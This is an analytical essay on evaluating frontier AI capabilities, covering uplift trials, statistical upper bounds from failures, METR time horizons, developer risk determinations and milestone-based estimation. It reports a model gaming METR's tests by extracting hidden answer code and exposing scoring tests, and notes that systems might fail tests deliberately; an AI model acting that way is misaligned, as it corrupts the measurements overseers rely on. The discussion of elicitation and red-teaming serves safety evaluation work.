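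They also gave 13 people a timed exam about the platform. With the same standard assistant, the four experts correctly answered 68.3% of the questions on which they consulted it, and the five novices 49.2%. With so few people, this is very weak evidence. The experts may also have scored higher because they already knew more of the answers, rather than because they used the assistant better.

Experts can also make poor use of an AI system. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Perhaps experts trust their own judgment when they shouldn't. An evaluator therefore can't assume that adding a few experts to her trial will reveal everything the system can do.

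Some 2026 tests give more direct evidence about experts and newer models. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) for Claude Mythos Preview includes an uplift trial on virology protocols and red-teaming in which experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. According to *Section 2*, a third party's notes on the card, participants with Mythos Preview scored well above the control group and made fewer critical errors than participants with an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The trial tested written protocols, so it doesn't contradict the weak laboratory results, but it does make them a poor guide to what newer models can contribute.

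In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A model could help such attackers even if novices in a laboratory got almost nothing from it.

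Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about a later version. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, finds that most of the case rests on the model's failures in red-teaming with experts and non-experts. Including experts makes the case much stronger than one built on novices alone, but it is still an inference from what some people failed to get out of a model.

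### Why test novices at all?

Novice trials can show how users' mistakes affect the outcome, which tests of the model alone can't. If a company wants to know what will happen when members of the public ask its chatbot about their symptoms, it needs to measure the public's mistakes too. A model that names the right condition 95% of the time is little use to a patient who leaves out the important symptom. Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models they tested was ready for direct patient care, and their evidence supports this even though the models did well alone.

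Anthropic argues that to evaluate misuse by unskilled people, evaluators need tests with real people in situations close to the feared one, and that they should compare AI with the easiest alternative, the internet. Otherwise an evaluator might blame the system for information that anyone could have found with a search engine. There are far more novices than trained virologists, so even a small increase in what novices can do might matter.

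A trial also avoids some of the difficulty of judging answers that the evaluator doesn't understand. In the laboratory trial, staff measured each participant's results against fixed criteria for each task, so they didn't have to decide whether a model's advice was good. Somebody with expertise still had to choose the tasks and criteria.

These trials are expensive, however, and the early ones were small. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven AI companies, Anthropic, with such a trial, though it didn't count OpenAI's 2024 trial. Anthropic's trial had eight to ten people in each group. If 153 people were too few to detect a doubling reliably when success was rare, groups of ten would have almost no chance of detecting one.

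### Evaluators and attackers

According to Barnett and Thiergart, evaluators can conclude from novices' failure that attackers will fail too only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding a system's dangerous abilities. Let E be the most that the evaluators can get the system to do, and A the most that an attacker can get it to do. If A ≤ E, and E falls short of the dangerous task, then A falls short of it as well. This argument works even if the evaluators don't know the system's true limit.

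In a novice trial, the participants do the elicitation, so E is only as high as they can make it. A trial on students with four hours of training is weak evidence about what a professional virologist could do with the model, or a team that has spent months learning how to question it. The result may not even apply to every amateur. The participants in the laboratory trial worked alone and couldn't study between sessions, while an amateur attacker could work with others and study. But the participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, which most amateurs would struggle to get. It isn't obvious whether the restrictions or the laboratory access matters more.

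Evaluators can give themselves an advantage by using versions of the model not trained to refuse dangerous requests, or by training a model specifically on the dangerous task, while the public gets only monitored access to the ordinary version. Hong and colleagues did some of this by turning off the safety classifiers. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outperform amateurs who lack resources and expertise, but might not match a state, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to estimate.

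This advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Attackers can then modify the model just as the evaluators did. The advantage also shrinks if the public gets better at using AI, because a trial measures what people could do with a model at the time.

Barnett and Thiergart partly accept the objection that the most skilled attackers don't need AI, so it hardly matters if they would get more out of it than the evaluators. A state might find it easier to do the work itself than to get help from a system with less expertise than its own scientists. But Barnett and Thiergart expect this to change once a system exceeds human ability, or makes an attack much cheaper by automating it, because it would then be worth a great deal of effort to draw out those abilities.

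Being better than the attackers at prompting isn't enough either. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart ask evaluators to justify two more assumptions: that they have considered every route to harm an attacker could find, and that nobody could do the dangerous task without being able to do the test task. An attacker who knows another route might succeed even though everybody in the trial failed. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to state these assumptions and defend them to outside experts. This seems reasonable, since a success rate doesn't show whether the assumptions hold.

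The table gives the conclusions that each trial supports.

| Trial | Who took part | What happened | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | 1,298 UK adults, 2024 models | Under 34.5% named a relevant condition; the models alone managed 94.9% | These models didn't help lay people with these cases, although they had the knowledge |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory, mid-2025 models | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without | A very large gain for similar novices is unlikely, but a doubling is possible; experts and newer models remain untested |
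| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices at a computer, mostly mid-2025 models | Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% | AI can greatly help novices answer hard biology questions; practical work may differ |
| OpenAI | 50 experts and 50 students, GPT-4 | Gains of 0.88 and 0.25 points out of 10, not significant | Smaller gains remain possible, and the trial can't show whether expertise increased them |
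| Li and colleagues | 13 software users, one assistant | Experts scored 68.3%, novices 49.2% | The experts scored higher, perhaps only because they already knew more |

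## What does an AI's failure on a test say about the limit of its ability?

An evaluator can also run the system on a hard task without human participants. If it fails ten times out of ten, it may still be able to do the task, because a system that succeeds occasionally could easily fail ten times in a row.

### Ten failures in a row

Let p be the chance that the system succeeds on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper limit on p is the value that would make such a streak only 5% likely:

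(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For ten failures, this gives an upper limit of about 26%. The evaluator can be fairly confident that the system succeeds less often than that, but she can't conclude much more. For a large number of runs n, the limit is close to 3/n, so she would need about 300 failures in a row to bring it down to 1%. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it runs each task six times. If all six runs fail, the upper limit for that task is 39%.

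How much this matters depends on how many times someone will try. If the true success rate is at the upper limit, anyone who repeats the evaluator's n runs has a 95% chance of at least one success, by the same equation. A 1% success rate is useless to a patient who asks a chatbot one question, but it might be enough for a hacker who can run a model 300 times overnight and knows at once when he has broken in.

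The limit also applies only to the task she tested. METR tested an agent built on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An evaluator who picked a task from the failing third could have run it 300 times and put the success rate below 1%, although the agent could reliably do other tasks of similar length. She would learn more about the agent's ability on a kind of task by testing many different examples than by running one many times.

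Finally, the limit holds only for the prompt, tools and computing budget she used. If she changes any of these, p may change, and the earlier failures put no limit on its new value.

### Why Barnett and Thiergart reject upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart build their case mostly on that last point. They argue that evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, so further training, better tools or a new way of interacting with it might turn failure into success. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% with a better scaffold. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, gives the starting point as 2%, but that was the score of an older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Barnett and Thiergart's comparison is more useful here because only the scaffold changed between the two scores.

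That result is from 2024, but the setup can still make a large difference. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar puzzles called ARC-AGI-3 when it used the neutral software that the test's organisers provide for every model. It scored 99.9% with software that rival developers can't use. Someone who saw only the first score might have thought that more than a third of the test was beyond the model.

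A model can also learn a skill from the material it is working with. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this makes it risky to test the parts of a dangerous task separately. A model that is half competent at each part might learn the rest while doing the task, and even a model that narrowly fails every part might complete the whole task.

One remedy is to train the model on the task before testing it. If it has seen many correct solutions and still fails, the failure is much better evidence that it lacks the ability. Evaluators can do this for known kinds of software flaws, because people can supply the examples. But nobody has examples of a skill that no human possesses, such as finding a kind of flaw that security researchers have never thought of. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that this method fails when a system's abilities exceed ours.

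Their argument is weaker for tasks where a computer can check the answer. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and the training process rewards the successful ones, so the evaluator needs a way to recognise a success but doesn't need an example of one. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that this training has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a new research direction. Evaluators therefore have the most trouble drawing out abilities whose results are hard to judge. Reinforcement learning also does little for a model that never succeeds, because there is nothing to reward.

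A system might also fail a test deliberately, and then its score would say very little about what it can do.

### What failure can show

Still, failure should be some evidence of a limit. If a student can't add two-digit numbers after a month of patient help, we don't suspect that he can secretly do a company's accounts.

A person who can't add can't do accounts, because accounts require addition. In the same way, if a dangerous task requires some easier task, a system that can't do the easier one can't do the dangerous one either. Testing the easier task also avoids much of the trouble with testing superhuman skills. People can already do the easier task, so they can write training examples, check the answers and notice when a test is unfair.

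Planned Obsolescence applies this reasoning to biological weapons. To teach a layperson to make one, an AI would presumably need to know a lot of virology and be able to work out why a laboratory procedure had gone wrong. An AI that can't do these things is probably safe in this respect, but one that can may still not be dangerous, because making a real weapon takes much more. The post objects that a developer can therefore use a failure to justify releasing a model, while a success only leads people to ask for a harder test.

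The post's own example also shows how easily the argument can go wrong. The research organisation FutureHouse tested models on laboratory procedures, and they did much worse than researchers with doctorates. But according to a footnote in the post, the human participants could use tools and the models couldn't. An evaluator who wanted to rely on this failure should at least have given the models web search.

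The result also went out of date quickly. FutureHouse released its test in July 2024. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* reports that by September, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on fixing errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access. One model's failure is at best evidence about that model, and developers replace their models every few months.

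In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart suggest that evaluators who know the field well enough might be able to show that an easier task is necessary for misuse. For that purpose, evaluators need to bound only what users could get out of the model.

They are much more pessimistic about a system that acts on its own. Such a system might use abilities that no human had managed to draw out, or reach a harmful goal without doing the easier task. Evaluators would need to draw out performance close to the system's true limit, and no one knows how to tell when they have done so.

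Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, give a mathematical model that helps to locate the disagreement. They place abilities on a single scale from harmless to very dangerous. Write y\* for the system's true level and ŷ for the highest level at which it passes a test. They assume that no system passes a test above its true level. The tests have a sensitivity r(u), roughly the rate at which they detect an ability at level u if the system has it. Then

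P(ŷ ≤ y) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y up to y\*.

If the sensitivity is a constant r and a system is a distance d above some danger threshold, the chance that every test above the threshold misses this is e^(−rd), which is about 5% when rd is 3. So an evaluator who knew r could use a set of failures to put an upper bound on the system's ability, because she would very probably have noticed if the system were more than 3/r above the threshold.

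But she has to know r, which depends on how good her elicitation is. Bova and colleagues admit that this will usually be hard to measure accurately. She could estimate it roughly by asking a second team to elicit abilities that a first team has already found in the same model, and counting how many the second team misses. The estimate would cover only abilities that somebody had been able to find, though.

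In the model, ŷ can't exceed the level of the hardest test. Once the system passes that level, the evaluator's underestimate grows by as much as the system improves. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing money between tests near the current estimate of the system's level and much harder ones.

Barnett and Thiergart say that a failed test "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that an ability is missing. Failure can be strong evidence when the ability requires being able to do the test task, the evaluators tried hard to elicit it, and the tests are known to be sensitive. Their stronger statement, that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, is true if a bound must be certain or cover everything that anyone might ever get the system to do, but few practical decisions require such a bound. The evidence from failure is weakest for abilities beyond our own, because we can't say with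 much confidence which easier tasks those abilities require.

### Errors in the answer key

An apparent failure may be a correct answer marked wrong, because the answer key can contain errors. Suppose an exam has 100 questions and the key is wrong on five of them. A perfect system scores 95. A weaker system that also answers those five correctly but misses three others scores 92. Each system loses five points to errors in the key, which is more than the three-point difference between them. If the weaker system had access to a leaked copy of the key and repeats its five errors, it scores 97, two points more than the perfect system.

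Errors in the answer key matter little when a system scores 30%, because they cause only a few of its failures. They matter much more near the top of the scale, where most of the remaining failures may be on questions whose listed answers are wrong. An evaluator who can't solve the questions can't tell whether the system or the key is right when they disagree.

Even experts make many such errors when the questions are hard enough. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. If every error had caused a right answer to be marked wrong, a perfect system would have scored 58% on the original version, and people might well have taken this as the limit of what AI could do in mathematics. Some of the errors may have been milder, but the old scores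 were poor evidence for an upper bound.

A much harder test leaves more room for scores to improve, but low scores can mislead too. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a test in November that covers 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology, and the best model scored 12%. *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, an article on the Turkish technology site Tamindir, reports that safety filters lowered the scores of two leading models. GPT-6 Astra came third overall, but it comes first with the three fields where the filters were active excluded. Some of its failures were therefore due to the filters rather than a lack of ability.

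Every model scored zero in law, which could mean that legal work is still beyond them all, or that the tasks were broken or the marking scheme was unreasonable. The best way to find out is to have lawyers do the tasks under the same rules and see whether they pass. METR does something similar when it times skilled people on most of its tasks and uses only the successful attempts, which at least shows that those tasks are possible.

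### How METR's time horizon lost its upper limit

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is 50%. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 had a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes.

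A model's success rate has to fall at some point as tasks get longer, and only failures on long tasks can show where. If a model fails often on tasks of four hours or more, the data give a quite precise estimate of the task length at which its success curve crosses a given rate. If it succeeds on nearly everything, a curve that crosses at 12 hours and one that crosses at 60 hours may fit about equally well.

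To stay ahead of this, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January 2026 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, which gave much tighter estimates for the strongest models. But Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, added in February, succeeded on more than 80% of the tasks, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of about 60 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview with a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above that, so it could no longer give a meaningful upper bound.

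METR could still measure a stricter standard. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the same model's horizon at 80% success was about four hours, and METR has many more tasks of that length. METR says it would need many more tasks to measure a horizon at 99%, which might seem even better to someone who needs reliability, and a few broken tasks could change the result.

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public model in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it made intermediate submissions containing hidden code that exposed the tests METR would use to score it. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts.

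| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so the middle interval runs from less than two days' work to more than five years'. METR didn't regard any of the three values as a robust measurement. None of the methods can be quite right, because a model that cheats hasn't shown whether it could have done the task honestly. Counting the attempt as a failure may underrate the model, and counting it as a success credits it with work it didn't do. Excluding it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

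Longer tasks can restore an upper limit for a while, but they are expensive. If METR paid two specialists per task to attempt 50 new 32-hour tasks, the attempts would take 3,200 hours, which could easily cost over a million dollars. This is one reason evaluators have looked for alternatives, such as scoring the milestones within a long task or giving systems open problems.

METR lengthened its tasks in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a test's longest tasks were four times as long as those the best model can finish, models would be able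 to finish them a little over seven months later.

The update also included tasks that call for judgment, and the models still failed at these. According to Newsroom America, METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. These failures are some evidence of a current limit. However, the staff had to rely on their own judgment of the designs, and they might have dismissed a good evaluation that none of them would have thought of.

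### Failures at work

Naam argues that even these horizons greatly overstate AI's ability. He relies on data from inside AI companies, where agents often fail at real research tasks. By his figures, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks would be 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

Similarly, OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some kinds of code. Kelly Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability, did Epoch's own work to the standard it expects of an employee.

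This is good evidence against treating a 16-hour horizon as a lower bound on everyday research. METR similarly warns that its tasks, unlike most real work, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It also says that somebody who already knew the project would often need less time than the people METR paid to do the tasks.

But these failures are much weaker evidence for an upper bound on ability. A busy researcher who gives an agent a vague instruction and gets a bad result hasn't seriously tried to elicit its full ability. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faulty tools, and says the uncertainty doesn't change his overall conclusions much. But he can't adjust for better ways to use the agents if nobody at the company has found them yet. His figures measure what companies are getting from AI now, as he intended.

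### How developers ruled out dangerous abilities in 2026

Many of developers' safety arguments relied on upper bounds on what their models could do. Around the start of 2025, Transformer described the usual argument as one from incompetence, which holds that a model that can't do dangerous things must be safe to release. The researcher Buck Shlegeris predicted that such arguments would fail within a year.

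Anthropic had used automated tests to show that its earlier models couldn't do the work of its own researchers, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of those tests in February 2026. So Anthropic instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could completely replace an entry-level colleague who worked remotely. They said no, and Anthropic decided that the model hadn't crossed the threshold for AI research.

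METR also had to rule out a dangerous ability in GPT-5.6 Sol without a usable test result. It concluded that the model wouldn't fully automate AI research, because other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI suggested the model wasn't far ahead of existing ones. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) likewise put the model below the company's "High" threshold for self-improvement, although OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risks.

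METR's inference was reasonable for a single model, since most models are only a little better than the previous ones, but it would be much less reasonable as a general policy. If every model passes because it is close to the one before, a series of small improvements can eventually cross any threshold without anyone objecting. Relying on the trend is also a poor way to detect a model that departs from it.

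OpenAI treated GPT-6 Astra differently, acting on the possibility of a dangerous ability before it had shown that the model had it. In August, Reuters reported that the company "cannot rule out" that the unreleased model would reach Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, and in September it announced that Astra had reached Critical.

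This reverses the burden of proof, which seems right when a mistake could be very harmful and the tests no longer give upper limits. But nobody can completely rule out an ability, for the reasons Barnett and Thiergart give, so a company that took "cannot rule out" literally would have to treat every model as dangerous. A company therefore has to state how much doubt it will accept, preferably before it sees the results.

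The September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes METR's summary of its outside evaluation (METR, 2026). METR wanted to know whether AI was already dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, or would do so with the new model. It had ten business days of access and used five tasks. METR said it had not tried to verify whether Anthropic complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

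Within weeks, a longer investigation by METR suggested that Anthropic was closer to its threshold than the card implied, or past it. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, compares the card's estimate of a speed-up of at least 1.5 times with METR's findings. METR reported in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. After reading the report, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Naam, however, cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that greater spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the faster progress.

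### Surveys, forecasts and outside reviewers

Anthropic's survey had some advantages over a benchmark. The researchers used the model on their own work, which is more varied than any test, and they knew what a junior colleague's job involves. That job was also below their own level, and people are generally better at judging work below their level than work above it.

But 16 colleagues at one company share a lot of information and habits, so their answers are weaker evidence than 16 independent opinions. If none of them had found the best way to use the model, all of them would have underrated it. They also work for the company that wants to release it, and an outsider can't easily check their answers. The method will get worse as models improve, because the staff will eventually have to judge whether a model can do something that none of them can.

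Forecasts don't depend on having a hard enough test, but recent ones about AI research have been too low, even when made by well-informed people who study the question for a living. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team hadn't expected AI to speed up research substantially, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts can still be useful, and Shlegeris's did fairly well. But these misses suggest that a forecast should come with a wide range, and that a developer who wants to rule something out should look at the top of it.

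Outside reviewers don't have the staff's interest in a release, so their judgment is worth more if they have enough access and can report what they find. METR's reviews have varied in both respects. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this requirement, but warns that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

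METR saw far more in its longer investigation of Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. In the report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, METR says it could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

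The best-informed reviewers may therefore be the least able to show their evidence. That leaves the rest of us in the position of Goldman's novice, who has to decide whether to trust an expert without being able to follow the expert's reasons. METR has published awkward results, including some that made its own measurements look unreliable, which is a fair reason to give its conclusions some weight. More reviewers would also help, provided they reached their conclusions separately. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has agreed to let in at least some embedded evaluators, who could presumably watch how its staff use a model for longer than a ten-day test allows. They would still need permission to publish what they found.

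## Can a hard task be judged from its parts or from easier versions?

If a system fails a long task every time, the evaluator knows only that its success rate is probably low. She may learn more by testing each part of the task separately, or by testing easier tasks of the same kind and extrapolating. Either way, she can estimate a success rate too low to measure directly. But she has to make assumptions about how the system would do the task, and these are least reliable when the system is better at it than she is.

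### Testing one milestone at a time

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the milestone method in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). A milestone is one of the ordered intermediate steps into which an evaluator divides a long task. One of their tasks was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and its milestones were downloading the software, creating the wallet and generating an address. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, explain how the method works and test it. If the system never completes the whole task, the evaluator does the following:

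1. She divides the task into milestones that the system must pass in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, she prepares a starting state in which the earlier milestones are already complete. She can use a solution written by a person, or copy the state from one of the system's own successful runs.
3. She runs the system many times from each starting state and records how often it passes the next milestone.
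4. She multiplies the success rates.

With n milestones, the estimate is

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁).

Suppose a task has two milestones and the system has a 5% chance of passing each, so it completes the whole task about once in 400 runs. If the evaluator runs the whole task 100 times, she has a 78% chance of seeing no successes. About 95 of those runs will stop at the first milestone, so she will learn little about the second. If she instead runs each milestone 100 times, she can expect about five successes at each, and the variance of her estimate of the whole-task success rate is roughly a tenth as large. This takes a similar amount of work because each run covers only part of the task.

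### Counting the expert's help

When the system can't pass a milestone even once, Phuong and colleagues bring in a human expert. Each time the system has to act, it generates several possible next steps, and the evaluator ranks them by the probability the system assigns to each. The expert reads down the list and picks the first step that he thinks will make progress. The further down the list he goes, the more help he has given.

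Choosing the option in place i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which corresponds to a probability of 1/(i(i + 1)). The first option counts as 1/2, the second as 1/6 and the third as 1/12, and the probabilities for all places add up to 1. The evaluator multiplies the probabilities from every step to estimate the chance that the system would have succeeded alone. If the expert picks the first option, then the third, then the second, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/12 × 1/6, or 1 in 144.

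Even the first option counts as only 1/2, which is too low when all the options are good, because the system then needed no help and the right value would be close to 1. Højmark and colleagues note that adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", could give it the same score as a very hard one. Ten such steps would divide the estimate by 1,024 but hardly change the system's real chance of success.

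The expert also has to recognise progress. If the system's first suggestion is a good step that he doesn't understand, he will pass over it and record more help than he gave. Weaker chess players have the same problem with a master's moves.

### How well the estimates matched real success rates

Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on ten short tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes do, such as debugging a script or working out who hadn't given a present in a Secret Santa exchange. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish to measure the real success rate, and ran each milestone another 100 times.

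The researchers first counted a full run as a success only if the model submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order. The milestone method did well by this standard, with only one of the ten real rates falling outside its 97.5% interval. They then counted every run with the right final answer, which is usually what people care about. The real rate was higher than the milestone estimate on all ten tasks, and above the upper limit on seven. The table gives five of the tasks.

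| Task | Real success rate | Milestone estimate | Upper limit of that estimate | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program, run it, modify it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Debug a script and use its output | 40% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 5.0% |
| Follow puzzles through a set of folders | 79% | 39.2% | 47.7% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 55.6% | 64.9% | 0.2% |
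| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 95.2% | 96.6% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates were too low because the models didn't always follow the planned route. In one task, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model worked in marathons per hour. In another, an intermediate question had only 12 possible answers, so a model that failed the earlier step could still guess correctly one time in 12.

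The expert-help estimates were much worse. They were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the real rates. A task that the model completed 91% of the time got a lower estimate than one it completed 3% of the time. On the doubling task, which has eight milestones, the method gave an estimate of about 1 in 256, which is what an expert would produce by picking the first option eight times in a row.

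An estimate that is too low does little harm if the evaluator wants a lower bound on the system's ability. If she wants an upper bound, the low estimate is dangerous because she will think the system is safer than it is.

The milestone method can also give estimates that are too high. In the first task in the table, only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all of them badly. The researchers' overall estimate was 0.1% when they started the second milestone from those runs, and 4.3% when they started it from a good solution written by a person. The real rate was 1% if the model had to get every milestone right.

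All these tasks were short and had a fairly natural order, so errors would probably be larger on more open-ended work. A programmer with a dozen bugs to fix, for example, can usually start with any of them. The lowest real success rate was also 3%, but evaluators want the milestone method mostly for much rarer successes. Checking an estimate of 1 in 10,000 would require running the whole task tens of thousands of times.

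### Ten failures at each of four milestones

Phuong and colleagues gave two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models a task called "Implement paper", which has four milestones. Both models failed all ten of their unaided runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate what such a record would show about someone who makes many attempts.

Let p be the chance of passing a milestone, and suppose it is the same for all four. With 40 failures and 97.5% confidence instead of 95%, the earlier formula for the upper limit gives

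p = 1 − 0.025^(1/40) ≈ 8.8%.

The chance of passing all four milestones in one uninterrupted run is then at most p⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. Equal rates are the worst case, because unequal rates would make this product smaller for the same 40 failures.

Forty failures on the whole task would have shown only that the system's success rate was below 8.8%. Testing milestones instead gives the evaluator a limit almost 1,500 times lower from the same number of runs, and each run is shorter. We should be a little suspicious of this lower limit, because it comes from assuming that the system has to overcome four separate obstacles, each with its own small chance of success.

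But the obstacles may not be separate. Suppose that 8.8% of users find a prompt that makes the model good enough at this kind of work to pass every milestone. If the evaluator starts each test with a new user, each run has an 8.8% chance of success, so 40 failures are as likely as in the calculation above. Yet the model would complete the whole task for 8.8% of users, not for 1 in 16,600. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example with two milestones and exclude such cases by assumption. An evaluator who can't tell whether she has found the best prompt isn't in a good position to make that assumption.

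### What happens after a failure

An attacker can try many times, so the evaluator also needs to know how quickly the risk rises with the number of attempts. This depends on how much progress the system loses when it fails. Suppose an attempt is one try at one milestone, and we accept at most a 1% risk that the system ever finishes the task.

If every failure sends the system back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. In B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a streak could start, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)p⁴. With p at 8.8%, this stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. (A more exact proof by computer extends this to 185.)

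If the system keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total, however many failures come between them. Its chance of finishing is about 0.8% within ten attempts and about 1.2% within 11, so the 1% ceiling holds only up to ten attempts. With 169 attempts, its chance of finishing would be more than 99.9%.

While the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts, B, roughly doubles the risk if each failure resets all progress. If the system keeps its progress after a failure, doubling B multiplies the risk by about 16, because the chance of getting four successes grows roughly in proportion to B⁴.

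The same 40 failures can therefore look quite reassuring or hardly reassuring at all, depending on whether the system can save its work, which it often can. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to train agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screen interface. When an agent passes a milestone, the developers save its workspace and a record of what it has done, what it has learned and what remains, and the next attempt starts from there. They do this because an agent may be capable of every stage of a long task and still struggle to finish it in one go. They use the method to produce training examples, but an attacker could do much the same with a dangerous task.

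Evaluators need far more tests when a system keeps its progress after a failure. For another four-milestone task, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate how many failures would show, at the same confidence, that a million attempts carry a risk of no more than 1 in 10,000. The evaluator needs about 1,200 if each failure resets all progress, but about 16 million if the system keeps its progress, which is too many to run in practice.

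Real tasks often lie between these extremes, with progress saved at some milestones but not others. The system then has to get through each stretch between saves without a failure, which is harder for long stretches than for short ones. For rare risks, the most efficient plan is usually to divide most of the tests equally among the milestones in the long stretches and run very few on the short stretches that a persistent attacker would almost certainly get through.

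### What a more capable system might do instead

These calculations assume that the system passes through each of the evaluator's milestones in order, and that nothing earlier in the task raises its chance of passing the next milestone above the rate in the tests. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state these assumptions and add that the milestone tests don't check whether they hold. The assumptions are reasonable for setting up a Bitcoin wallet, since it is hard to see how anyone could generate the address before creating the wallet, but they could all be false for a system that is better than its evaluators.

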